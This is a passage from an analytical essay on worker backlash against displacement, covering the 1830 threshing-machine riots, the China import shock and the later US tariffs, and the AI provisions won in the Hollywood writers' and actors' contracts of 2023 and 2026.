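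The result for inventors is even weaker evidence about displacement, because it covers patents of every kind. Fear of machine-breakers might have discouraged someone from inventing a thresher, but why it would discourage most other inventions is less clear. A general decline in the areas that had riots seems at least as likely an explanation.

### When the machines came back

Historians who have studied farm records and local newspapers give a better idea of how long the effect lasted. According to Collins, many farmers put their threshers away after the riots to placate the labourers or because their landlords told them to. Griffin describes farmers who tried to repair or replace broken machines and then suffered arson attacks over the following months and years. Labourers kept breaking threshers in some places, including East Kent, but this later became rare because so few machines were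 left.

Hostility spread to other equipment. Arsonists attacked the property of farmers who adopted steam engines early, and labourers who were used to harvesting with sickles broke scythes.

According to Collins, threshing machines spread faster after 1835. Griffin puts their return to general use later, but the two dates are compatible, since machines would have taken some years to become common again after farmers resumed buying them. Hobsbawm's view that they never really came back therefore seems right for the early 1830s but too strong for later decades.

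Cheap labour is the main rival explanation for the gap. Collins quotes a Northamptonshire farmer who hardly ever used a threshing machine because his parish had many people and too few jobs. In a survey published in 1852, the agricultural writer James Caird described an Oxfordshire farmer who had his men dig with spades instead of ploughing. Caprettini and Voth cite this as evidence that farmers feared protest, but the passage they quote is about finding work for a surplus of men. Even William Cobbett, who had defended machinery in 1816, argued after the riots that threshing machines did not pay.

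If threshing machines were barely worth having, their spread might have stalled in the 1830s even without riots. Collins links their faster spread after 1835 to farms needing more labour, and the still faster spread after 1850 to workers leaving the countryside. On this view, farmers returned to the machines because labour became scarcer, and fear of riots had little influence on their decisions.

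But labour had also been cheap before the riots. The farm depression was at its worst in 1822, when jobs were scarce and wages very low, and the machines had still been spreading. Cheap labour can explain why farmers bought threshing machines slowly, but not why machines that had run for years disappeared from whole districts within a few weeks in 1830.

The two explanations also work together. A farmer who already owned a thresher might keep using it even if he would not buy another at full price. Once rioters had broken it, he had to decide whether a new one was worth the money, and with plenty of labourers available and a real risk of fire, many farmers must have decided it was not. In a district short of workers, the same riots would probably have kept threshers out for less time.

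The riots may also have had a small lasting effect. Collins thinks employers were still applying the lessons of 1830 in the 1860s. Many farmers at first threshed only their wheat by machine and left the barley to men with flails, to avoid displacing too many people at once. But Hobsbawm and Rudé thought barley was cheaper to thresh by hand anyway, at least compared with using the early machines. If so, the farmers gave up little by threshing it by hand.

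### Wages and winter work

The labourers' wage gains disappeared much sooner. Many farmers had agreed to a minimum wage in front of crowds, but they and the parish authorities soon broke such promises. On 4 December 1830, weeks after the riots reached Sussex, road workers from West Chiltington marched to the magistrates at Petworth to complain that their parish had broken its agreement. Hobsbawm also concluded that the wage concessions did not last.

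It makes sense that the gains against machines lasted longer than the wage gains. An employer could cut wages again in a day at no cost, but replacing a thresher was expensive, and the new one could be burned too. The riots also prompted many landowners to rent out allotments, where some labourers could grow food.

It is harder to tell how much winter work the labourers got back. Hand threshing must have returned wherever the machines disappeared, because farmers still had the same grain to thresh. But unemployment figures don't show a clear benefit. In 574 parishes covered by a government inquiry in the early 1830s, unemployment was on average 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer. Caprettini and Voth found that this gap was about two points wider in parishes where threshing machines had spread before the riots.

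They take this as a sign of the harm the machines did. But the figures date from after the riots, when many of the machines had gone. If threshers had been the main cause of winter unemployment, their removal should have narrowed the gap. Perhaps more machines survived than Griffin and Collins suggest. Or perhaps wheat parishes always had many idle men in winter, because farmers there needed so many workers for the harvest.

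Winter unemployment did fall later in the decade, while threshing machines were spreading again. Collins reports that the number of able-bodied men on poor relief in five Norfolk districts dropped by 20 percent between 1835 and 1840. Some of that drop may only reflect the new Poor Law of 1834, which made relief harder to get. Still, the drop suggests that demand for other farm work mattered to labourers at least as much as whether their employers owned a threshing machine.

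### A delay of five to ten years

In the parts of southern and eastern England where rioters destroyed most of the machines, they probably delayed mechanical threshing by five to ten years. They almost certainly caused a delay of at least a few years, because farmers stopped using the machines during the riots or soon after, and historians agree that threshers were scarce for years. A delay close to ten years is much less certain, because by the late 1830s cheap labour may have been doing more than fear to keep farmers from using the machines. The 42 percent estimate is too weak to settle how much each contributed.

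The delay for England as a whole was shorter, since large areas had few or no attacks on threshers. The riots are unlikely to have permanently reduced the use of threshers for wheat. They may have done so for barley, but farmers might have kept using the flail for that crop even without the riots.

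## The view that political backlash comes late and misses its cause: the China trade shock

English farm labourers in 1830 could break the machines on nearby farms that had taken their winter work. American factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s had no such machines to break, but they could vote, which very few of the English machine-breakers could. The factory workers eventually got large tariffs on Chinese goods, but the tariffs came about eight years after the surge in imports had levelled off, and they brought back few jobs, if any.

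### How large the shock was

Economists usually date the shock from 1992, when China's leader Deng Xiaoping extended his market reforms to foreign trade and investment. China supplied about 3 percent of the world's manufactured exports in 1991 and nearly 18 percent in 2015, but its share of American imports levelled off around 2010. American voters had little to do with the levelling off, which *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) attributes mainly to events in China. The easy gains from moving workers out of the countryside and out of state-owned firms had dwindled, and the government had started to reverse some of its reforms.

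To measure how hard the imports hit each part of the United States, the three economists divided the mainland into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. If furniture factories employ 10 percent of a zone's workers, and imports of Chinese furniture grow by an amount equal to 20 percent of the American furniture market, furniture adds 2 points to the zone's exposure (10 percent of 20). A zone's total exposure is the sum over all industries. The median zone's total grew by about 0.75 points per decade between 2000 and 2012, so the zone in this example would have been hit unusually hard.

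Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, or because American factories are failing for reasons unrelated to China. To isolate the part of the increase that China caused, Autor, Dorn and Hanson looked at how fast China's exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, grew. If Chinese furniture sales were rising in those countries too, the cause was probably Chinese factories rather than something specific to North Carolina.

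By 2019, they estimate, import competition had lowered the share of working-age Americans with factory jobs by 1.54 percentage points, a little over half of the total decline since the start of the century. About 86 percent of that loss became a fall in the overall employment rate, so other local employers had made up little of it. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and those aged 25 to 39. Most of the people affected did not exit, in Hirschman's terms, and could still vote in the places where the jobs had been lost.

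The best-known figures are national. According to *Economists argue about the impact of Chinese imports on America* (2017), a press account of the research, the three economists attributed a quarter of the fall in factory jobs between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. In later work with Daron Acemoglu and another co-author, they estimated the loss from these imports at about 2.35 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

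### Whether the estimates are too high

The fullest criticism of these totals is *You Autor Know* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. It compares two hypothetical zones, each with 200,000 working-age people and 20,000 factory workers. One is more exposed to Chinese imports than 90 percent of zones, and the other is less exposed than 90 percent. By the original estimates, published in 2013, the first zone would have had about 2,700 fewer factory workers than the second by 2007, but only 900 fewer than a zone of median exposure.

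Other researchers have found smaller effects still. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel used a different statistical method and got an effect 55 percent smaller than the original. Bloom and colleagues compared 1997 with 2007 because workplace data are better in years with a full economic census, and the effect shrank by 58 percent. Jakubik and Stolzenburg subtracted the American-made content of Chinese imports, such as the design of a phone assembled in China, and the implied job losses fell by a similar amount. AEI presumes that combining such corrections would shrink the estimate further, which may be true, but corrections that overlap would not simply add up.

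A deeper problem with the national totals is that they rely on comparisons between places, which show how much worse exposed zones did than sheltered ones but miss any effect that all zones shared. If cheap Chinese parts helped factories everywhere expand, the comparison would leave that gain out. The totals may also include jobs that would have gone to Vietnam or to machines even without competition from China.

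Jonathan Rothwell, an economist at the polling firm Gallup, argued that Autor, Dorn and Hanson had confused the effects of Chinese imports with those of other troubles that struck manufacturing in the 2000s. When he let the effect of a zone's initial dependence on factories differ between the 1990s and the 2000s, several of their results weakened. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2017), in *Comment on Jonathan Rothwell’s Critique of Autor, Dorn, and Hanson (2013)*, replied that if the two decades differed, he should have let the effect of imports differ as well. When they did so, imports still had a statistically significant effect on 15 of the 19 outcomes for which they had originally found one. The results for factory jobs held either way, while those for wages were less robust.

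Feenstra, Ma and Xu argued that Autor, Dorn and Hanson had mixed up the effects of imports with those of house-price changes. Adding house prices to the analysis cut the estimated effect on total employment by more than half. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2017) replied in *Response to Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma, and Yuan Xu’s Comment* that house prices fall because factories close, so controlling for them removes part of the effect being measured. When they controlled only for the part of house-price changes that imports could not explain, the estimate returned almost to its original size.

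The objection is sound, but the new test is weaker than it looks. The authors had already removed everything connected with imports from the house-price changes, so including what remained could hardly have altered the estimate for imports.

Neither reply addresses the later studies that halved the estimated effect. The 2021 paper discusses newer methods like those Borusyak and colleagues used and concludes that they leave the basic finding intact, but that conclusion is more about the effect's direction than its size. We can be fairly confident that Chinese imports reduced factory employment in exposed places, but the number of jobs lost could easily be half the original estimate.

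It is less clear whether other work made up for the losses, and the authors' estimates vary widely. In their reply to Feenstra and colleagues, new jobs outside manufacturing typically offset 50 to 60 percent of the losses up to 2007, while their 2021 paper implies an offset of about 14 percent by 2019. Bloom and colleagues found that such jobs more than replaced the lost ones.

### From lost jobs to votes

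AEI doubts that losses of this size could have caused a populist revolt by themselves, and they probably didn't. But the places that lost factories did shift politically, and members of Congress noticed early.

Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), in *How Legislators Respond to Localized Economic Shocks*, studied votes in the House of Representatives from 1990 to 2010. Members whose districts faced more Chinese competition voted in a more protectionist direction on trade bills, but no differently on other bills. The shock did not make them more likely to lose their seats, and Feigenbaum and Hall suggest that this was because of their protectionist votes. If so, the early political response mostly protected incumbents, who could vote against trade bills as their constituents wanted, whether or not those votes changed the law.

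Later the districts elected different kinds of politicians. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi followed elections from 2000 to 2016. Exposed counties became more likely to elect conservative Republicans if they had a white majority, and liberal Democrats if minorities formed the majority. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both. The authors call their evidence strong but not definitive. The polarisation may have made a joint response to the job losses harder, since the two groups of newcomers agreed on little.

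Trade became a central issue in the 2016 presidential campaign, when Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, the runner-up for the Democratic nomination, both demanded more protection for factory workers. Most Americans had not turned against globalisation, but counties more exposed to Chinese imports had shifted towards the Republicans. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a modest effect would have been enough to change the result there.

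*Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) found that British regions hit harder by Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum. The shift extended beyond people whose own jobs were at risk, so voters seem to have reacted to the decline of their region as a whole. Leaving the EU raised barriers to trade with Britain's nearest neighbours, which had not caused the shock, and did nothing in itself to slow Chinese imports. Even if the vote had come twenty years earlier, it could hardly have slowed the displacement of jobs by Chinese factories.

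### Eight years late

In February 2018 the United States put new tariffs on washing machines and solar panels, and in March it added tariffs on steel and aluminium. Broad tariffs on Chinese goods began that summer. The United States had put duties on particular Chinese products before, but its average tariff on Chinese goods was only 3.1 percent at the start of the trade war. The response therefore came about eight years after the shock peaked, around 2010, and about sixteen years after China joined the WTO.

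Eight years understates the delay, because about 80 percent of the growth in exposure between 2000 and 2012 had happened by 2007. But factory employment in exposed zones kept falling relative to other places well after 2010, so there were still some jobs for a tariff to protect in 2018.

The backlash lagged partly because evidence of the harm came late. Autor and colleagues recall that, until fairly recently, most economists expected the losses from trade to spread thinly across the country. They thought a furniture worker in Hickory, North Carolina, would suffer little more than a similarly skilled service worker in Houston. The study that did most to overturn this view appeared in 2013, three years after the shock had peaked. Meadows's warning about feedback that arrives too late fits this case well. The workers knew what had happened to them, but they were a minority concentrated in particular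 regions, and both parties had leaders who supported open trade.

### What the tariffs did to jobs

Over 2018 and 2019, the average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from 3.1 to 21.0 percent, and China's average tariff on American goods rose from 8.0 to 21.8 percent. The two governments called a truce in January 2020 but left most of the tariffs in place. As Autor and colleagues point out, the averages stayed near 20 percent for five years, through all of Joe Biden's presidency. Employers therefore had a long time to respond.

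In the June 2026 version of *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor and colleagues tested whether the tariffs created jobs in the places they protected. A zone counts as more protected if its workers make goods on which tariffs rose steeply, if imports from the targeted countries had held a large share of the market for those goods, and if its factories sell mainly to Americans. They calculated protection separately for 373 industries, and did the same for foreign tariffs on each zone's exports. They then tracked monthly employment in all 722 zones from January 2018 to December 2023, adjusting for each zone's mix of industries, earlier employment trend and job losses at the start of the pandemic.

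American tariffs raised the employment rate in the average zone by an estimated 0.07 percentage points through 2023, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Even a gain of about 0.2 points, the most the margin of error allows, would offset only around a sixth of the fall in the employment rate that the same economists attribute to Chinese imports.

The small gains they found were mostly outside manufacturing. Estimated employment fell in industries, such as machinery and metal products, that used a lot of newly taxed materials, although that estimate is also imprecise. Foreign retaliation did measurable harm in 2018 and 2019, especially to farming and transport, but the effect faded. The government paid farmers more than $23 billion in compensation. Unlike the tariffs, these subsidies had a statistically clear positive effect on local jobs, though the effect was tiny when averaged over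 the whole country.

Although the tariffs created no new jobs, they did reduce imports from the targeted countries, and other foreign suppliers made up only a small part of the difference. Protected American industries sold more, but half or more of the increase came from higher prices, and these industries increased their spending on machinery by considerably more than their payrolls. The American tariffs raised per-capita income in the average zone by an estimated $157 a year in 2018–19. About two thirds of that gain was income from capital, and the gain had faded by 2023.

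The loop failed at its last step, from constraint to jobs. Voters had pushed the government into restraining imports, and imports from the targeted countries fell, but the employers who gained from this could use the gain for things other than hiring. Similarly, in Norwich, weavers may have kept out the machines, but the trade declined anyway.

### Why the tariffs won votes anyway

The tariffs did much better politically. Autor and colleagues estimate that the tariffs raised Trump's share of the two-party vote by about 0.8 percentage points in the average zone across the 2020 and 2024 elections. The effect was larger in several swing states because those states had more protected industries. They calculate that without it, Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024 and won Pennsylvania by only about 4,000 votes, which would have triggered a recount.

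The evidence is more mixed for the first years of the trade war. Other researchers found that foreign retaliation lost the Republicans more votes in the 2018 congressional elections than the tariffs gained them. Autor and colleagues covered later elections and the larger tariffs of 2019, and found that retaliation led to only a small loss of votes.

The Republican gain was larger where the China shock had been worse, averaging 1.07 points in the more exposed half of zones and 0.46 points in the rest. Autor and colleagues take this as a sign that voters in the worst-hit places were rewarding Trump for confronting China. But the tariffs also protected those places about 2.3 times as heavily, almost exactly the ratio between the two vote gains. Each unit of protection therefore brought about the same vote gain in both groups, so the comparison does not show that people with worse memories of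 the shock were more grateful.

Autor and colleagues found no sign that voters believed the tariffs were creating jobs. People in protected states did not search the internet for "tariffs" more than others, and residents of protected zones were no more likely to report that their household income had improved. In a national poll from August 2019, 80 percent of Republican voters supported the tariffs, yet 60 percent of them agreed that American consumers were paying for them. More than a third thought the tariffs hurt the United States more than China.

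Many people therefore supported a policy that they expected to cost them money. They may have wanted the government to stand up for their industry or region after years of seeming not to, and a tariff announcement does that immediately. Conversely, after NAFTA, the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, took effect in 1994, less-educated voters in exposed manufacturing regions turned away from the Democrats, whom they apparently blamed for abandoning them.

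This is not irrational, but it makes a poor balancing loop. In a working loop, pressure on the government continues until job losses slow. Here the pressure eased when the government acted, even though employment in the protected places had not measurably improved. A politician who gets the votes either way has a reason to impose more tariffs and little reason to find out which ones help workers and which only raise prices.

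### The case for the tariffs

Supporters of tariffs can defend them on other grounds. The steel and aluminium tariffs rested legally on national security, and a government that fears war may want steelworks at home even if they employ no more people than before. The drop in imports from China counts as a success by that standard, though it does not measure displacement. Some industries also sold more and made money for their owners, at least for a time.

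The argument about time is more relevant to jobs. Companies take years to plan and build a factory, and they may wait to see whether a tariff will outlast the president who imposed it. On this view, the jobs will come later, as firms bring production back from abroad (reshoring). That was a reasonable reply in 2019 but a much weaker one by the end of 2023, when the tariffs had lasted five years under presidents of both parties and the employment estimates had hardly changed.

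A tariff may work better before jobs are lost than after. In 2024 the Biden administration set a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars, which then had almost no share of the American market. If that tariff saves jobs, it will do so by preventing losses, and comparisons of places that had already lost their factories would not detect that effect. The failure of the 2018 tariffs to restore jobs is therefore better evidence about protection that comes after job losses than about protection in general.

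### Tariffs and factory jobs in 2025 and 2026

Trump returned to office in 2025 and raised tariffs much further, on goods from most of the world. He based many of the new ones on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for national emergencies. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law did not let him impose tariffs. According to the United States Studies Centre's *By the numbers* (2026), the ruling cancelled both his worldwide "reciprocal" tariffs and a separate set on Mexico, Canada and China.

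The ruling did not undo the earlier backlash. It left in place the broad tariffs on Chinese goods from Trump's first term and those on steel, aluminium and cars, because they rest on other laws (DLA Piper, 2026). Hillman (2026), in *The Supreme Court Clipped Trump’s Tariff Powers—and Opened New Trade Battlefronts*, also describes the ruling's reach as narrow. Trump immediately replaced part of what he had lost with a 10 percent tariff on almost all imports, which he then said he would raise to 15 percent. The law behind it allows such a tariff for only 150 days and does not let the president single out particular countries. The Levy Institute's *The US Supreme Court Rules and Future Prospects of Trump’s Tariff Gambit* reports that he also announced new investigations that could justify further tariffs.

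Factory employment fell while the new tariffs were going up and recovered after the Court struck many of them down. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that American factories cut 113,000 jobs in 2025 and added 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026. Smith's *November Jobs Report* (2026) reports that they added another 13,000 in November, so factory employment was roughly back where it was at the start of 2025.

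The tariffs cannot be blamed for the whole fall, since hiring was weak across most of the economy in 2025, partly because employers could not predict trade policy from one month to the next. The Court cannot be credited with the recovery either, since much of the growth in 2026 came from a boom in building data centres for AI, which need factory-made equipment. Nobody has yet compared protected and unprotected places for these years the way Autor and colleagues did for the first trade war. So far, though, the national figures show no sign of the manufacturing revival that the tariffs were supposed to bring.

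### Blaming trade for what machines did

The tariffs targeted imports, which had put many of their supporters out of work. But workers displaced by machines often vote for candidates who promise to restrain something other than automation.

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, found that support for Trump in 2016 rose more where local industries were more exposed to robots. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Clinton if the use of robots had not grown in the years just before the election. The trade economists say Chinese imports decided the same three states. Both calculations could be right, because any of several causes could have changed the result in a race that close. But neither is a good measure of how much its cause mattered compared with the others.

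The pattern also holds for individuals in Europe. In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig examined elections in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. People whose backgrounds made them more likely to work in jobs that robots could take over were also more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Those parties campaigned mostly against immigration and the European Union and said little about robots. Their success gave manufacturers no reason to install fewer robots.

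In *Misattributed Blame?*, Wu (2022) analysed a 2016 national survey of American voters. Workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and favour limits on immigration, even after she allowed for the usual explanations of those views. She concludes that many people blame foreigners for harm done by technology.

Her data fit that conclusion but do not prove it. Someone who knows that a machine is the main threat to his job may still want less competition from imports and immigrants for the jobs that remain. He may also think that governments can limit imports more easily than automation, which is probably true. *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (Di Tella and Rodrik, 2020) gives some support to this alternative explanation. Di Tella and Rodrik described layoffs to people in online surveys and varied the cause, which was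 new technology in some versions and foreign competition in others. Demand for protection was strongest when the cause was trade, but across the different causes, people who wanted the government to act leaned heavily towards restricting imports.

Whether these voters are mistaken or merely choosing the easier target makes little difference to the loop, because either way their anger puts no pressure on the employers who are buying the machines, and it may even encourage them to buy more. When tariffs shielded American manufacturers from foreign competitors after 2018, they put more of their extra spending into machinery than into wages. Workers who lose their jobs to robots and then vote for tariffs could therefore speed up the automation that displaced them.

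## The view that backlash sets the terms but not the pace: the Hollywood strikes

Hollywood's writers and actors targeted the technology they feared, and they acted before it had taken many of their jobs. The backlash against Chinese imports had been weakened by poor targeting and late timing. The writers and actors also had unusual leverage, because no machine in 2023 could keep a television series going without them. If organised workers can slow a technology by bargaining, they should have been able to do so in Hollywood.

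The usual lesson drawn from the strikes is that unions can set the terms on which studios use AI, but not how fast it spreads. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, a trade-press analysis from 2026, treats an outright ban on AI as impossible for any union to negotiate.

But the terms of a contract can affect the pace of displacement. A studio that must pay an actor her full daily wage whenever it uses her digital double saves nothing on her wages by using it. So whether the contracts slow displacement depends on which uses of AI they forbid or make expensive.

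### What AI could do in 2023, and what the unions wanted

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the writers' contract had about five months left. Chatbots of that generation could draft an outline or a page of dialogue in seconds, but the writing was bland and long plots were incoherent. The obvious danger was that a producer would use one to generate a bad script and pay a writer a reduced fee to fix it. According to Written By, the writers' union's magazine, studios were already looking for ways to give more work to fewer writers. Coyle (2023), in *A.I. is one of the main reasons that Hollywood writers are on strike*, describes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, inviting people to imagine using AI to rewrite the end of "Game of Thrones".

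Actors faced a more mature technology. Studios could already scan a performer's face and body and put the copy into scenes that the performer never shot.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike for 148 days, starting in May 2023. AI was one item in the long list of demands that the WGA (2023) published as talks broke down. The guild valued its demands at about $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million. Writers wanted more money from streaming services, including extra pay for popular shows, and a minimum number of writers on most series. They also asked that AI not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that nobody train it on their work. The studios, bargaining together as the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), rejected the AI demands and offered a yearly meeting about new technology.

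The strike changed the studios' position. According to Good Morning America's *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios*, by the 113th day the studios were offering raises of 13 percent over three years and a promise that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script. The final contract raised most minimum rates by the same 13 percent, counting compounding, so the last five weeks of the strike did not win a larger general raise, whatever else they won.

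The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, struck for 118 days, from 14 July to 9 November. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios had wanted to scan extras, pay them for half a day and use the copies for any purpose. The union demanded informed consent and fair pay for every copy. It also asked for an 11 percent raise in the first year and got 7 percent (DLA Piper, 2023).

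### The writers' clauses

The WGA's summary of the 2023 contract says AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", the contract's term for scripts and similar work. In practice, this rule governs pay and credit. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, explains that text from generative AI does not count as literary material, or as source material when the guild decides credits. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay, it must treat her as the first writer and cannot pay her only a rewrite fee. The studio may still generate as many drafts as it likes, but this does not reduce her fee.

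This rule doesn't require a studio to hire a writer for a script written entirely by a machine. But studios have another reason to hire one, because American copyright law doesn't protect text that no human wrote, and a studio would struggle to build a franchise on a script that anyone may copy.

Studios must also tell a writer if any material they give her contains AI-generated text. This rule requires only disclosure, but the pay rule depends on it, since a writer who did not know that AI had written a draft could not claim a first writer's fee. The requirement does not cover AI uses that writers do not see, such as an executive using a chatbot to decide which scripts to reject.

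A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, but a writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees. This protects writers who dislike the tools. It doesn't stop other writers from using AI to produce more pages, so that studios need fewer writers, which may be the most likely way for jobs to be lost. With work scarce, a writer who is slower without AI may feel she has little choice but to use it.

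The guild had asked for a ban on training AI on writers' work, but the contract only reserves the guild's right to argue that such training is illegal or breaks the contract. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies, urging them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work by AI companies.

The rule with the most direct effect on job numbers sets a minimum number of writers per series and does not mention AI. A series of six or fewer episodes now needs at least three writers, one of seven to twelve episodes needs five, and a longer one needs six. A studio cannot go below these numbers even if software makes each writer faster. Some dockworkers' contracts restrict the automated machines themselves, while this rule applies whatever machines the studio buys. But the minimums are low. The guild had asked for seven writers on an eight-episode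 series and got five. The requirement also does not apply if one writer writes every episode, and it cannot protect anyone on a series that a studio decides not to make.

### The actors' clauses

The actors' contract regulates AI in more detail, mainly through rules on digital replicas, which are copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. According to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), a producer making a replica with the performer's participation must give 48 hours' notice and get her written consent. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) adds that the employer owns the replica but cannot use it without her consent and, in most cases, further payment.

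A producer who uses a performer's digital replica owes her roughly what she would have earned in person. Suppose an actor earns $2,000 a day, and the producer estimates that the scenes with her replica would have taken her three days to shoot. He owes her $6,000, so she works three fewer days for the same pay. He also owes residuals (payments for later showings) if the replica stays in the film. He owes nothing extra if the replica appears in a scene that she also performed in person, or if her existing fee would have covered the work. The rule removes the saving on wages, but the producer may still use a replica to save on hotels, make-up and shooting days.

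Requiring consent protects stars better than extras, because a producer can ask for it in the employment contract and an extra who refuses to sign may not get the job. SAG-AFTRA's contract also exempts "tiling", the old practice of copying a small crowd to make a large one. The union did win more covered positions for extras on the West Coast, and it projected 10,700 additional days of covered work a year. Some of that may be work that non-union extras already did, now on better terms.

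The 2023 contract also required producers to get consent and bargain over the fee for replicas they built without the performer's involvement, for example from old footage. It set no minimum fee and made exceptions for constitutionally protected speech, such as parody and docudrama. It let producers alter a performance without consent for many ordinary purposes, including timing, visual effects and matching an actor's lips and voice to a foreign language.

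The weakest clause covered synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that look like real people but not like any particular person. A producer who wanted to use one in place of a human actor had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any", so the payment could be zero. If the producer broke the rule, the union could win money but could not stop the film. DLA Piper called this a key area that the agreement did not address. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, defended the clause in KCRW's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA’s contract’s AI language*, arguing that notice and the right to bargain gave the union a position to build on, as it did in 2026.

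### New contracts without a strike

Both unions reached new deals with the studios in 2026 without striking. The WGA (2026) announced in April that 90 percent of voting members had approved a contract that runs to 1 May 2030. The actors approved theirs, which runs to 30 June 2030, on 4 June with 91 percent in favour. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* puts turnout in the actors' vote at only 19 percent. Turnout was 38 percent in 2023.

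The writers kept all their AI terms from 2023. According to the WGA's summary, they also gained a right to written notice when a studio licenses their scripts, or the films and shows made from them, to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, but the studio does not have to agree to pay. Mondaq's *AI Stays At Center Stage At Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* describes the duty to give notice as covering licences to outside companies for publicly available AI systems. A private system for a studio's own use would apparently fall outside it. The studio Lionsgate announced a deal for a system of that kind with the AI company Runway in September 2024.

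Money for the guild's health fund mattered more to writers this time. The fund was in trouble partly because fewer writers had jobs, and the studios agreed to contribute an extra $280 million over four years. Minimum rates will rise by 10.5 percent over those four years, before compounding, compared with 12.5 percent over three years in the previous contract. The loss of jobs had probably reduced the guild's bargaining power, since writers who had lost months of income in 2023 were in a poor position to strike again.

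The actors made larger gains on AI. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes a deal in which studios declare that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role a human could play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. Studios must show that value even compared with a digital replica of a real actor, which would require the actor's consent and usually pay. If a studio breaks the rules, the union can seek damages larger than a human actor's fee for the part.

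The contract does not define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland gives the example of a stunt that is too dangerous or physically impossible for a person, but a studio may propose something broader. He expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is costly for a production that has already booked stages and crews. In TAG24's *Hollywood studios and actors' union agree to new AI protections*, he calls the rule "a very strong disincentive", though not quite a complete prohibition.

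Observers had expected the union to propose a simpler rule, the "Tilly Tax", named after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. A studio would have paid a human actor's fee into a fund whenever it used a synthetic performer. Two studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because such performers were still hypothetical for the studios.

The tax would have set a definite price, but the price under the clause is uncertain. That uncertainty should deter a studio that would save only one actor's wages. It may matter much less to a studio that could generate whole scenes instead of building sets and hiring a crew, because even several times an actor's fee could be a small part of its savings.

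Other changes closed gaps in the 2023 contract. Producers must now pay at least the daily minimum for a replica made without the performer's involvement. For films that start shooting in July 2027 or later, they need an actor's consent before using her replica to dub her into another language. During a strike, they may not use replicas to do work that the performers could refuse. This protects the union's leverage, much as smashing frames in Nottinghamshire kept strike-breakers from using them.

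In return, the studios got a longer contract. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that they proposed a four-year term instead of the usual three to make the industry more stable. Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged that generative tools had advanced a great deal in the three years since the strikes. The tools may change at least as much before either union can bargain over a new contract.

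### Why the writing jobs disappeared

The contracts did not prevent a steep fall in work. The WGA counted 3,138 television writing jobs in the 2022–23 season and 1,819 in the next, a drop of 42 percent. It also counted the series that aired, so we can calculate the average number of writing jobs per series.

| Season | Series | Writing jobs | Jobs per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 345 | 3,011 | 8.7 |
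| 2019–20 | 345 | 2,722 | 7.9 |
| 2022–23 | 362 | 3,138 | 8.7 |
| 2023–24 | 228 | 1,819 | 8.0 |

Most of the writing jobs lost in 2023–24 disappeared because studios made fewer series. If each series had employed as many writers as the year before, the industry would still have lost about 1,160 jobs, or 88 percent of the actual loss. The average series still employed about as many writers as in 2019–20, three years before ChatGPT, whereas we would expect smaller staffs if AI had been doing writers' work. Junior jobs fell only slightly more than senior ones, by 46 percent compared with 40.

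The guild blamed the decline of cable television, the strike, and the end of a streaming boom in which companies had ordered far more series than they could profit from. It attributed the strike to the studios' refusal to negotiate. It did not mention AI, though it was campaigning against AI companies and had reason to blame them. TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes* adds that some productions had left the country for tax incentives. Those moves would hurt Los Angeles crews more than writers, who can work from California on a show filmed abroad.

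Some writers stopped getting work well before either ChatGPT or the strike. OPB (2024) interviewed Jon Sherman, who had written for the original "Frasier" and was a strike captain. By June 2024 he had gone three years without a writing assignment.

The evidence on film writing is harder to interpret. Between 2022 and 2024 the number of films released hardly changed, but the number of screenwriters with work in the first nine months of the year fell by 15 percent. Their total earnings fell by only 6 percent, so those who still had work earned about 10 percent more on average. AI might have let fewer people do the same writing, but it seems likelier that studios commissioned fewer new scripts. Films take years to make, so most of those released in 2024 had scripts from before the slump, and a drop in commissions would not yet have reduced the number of releases.

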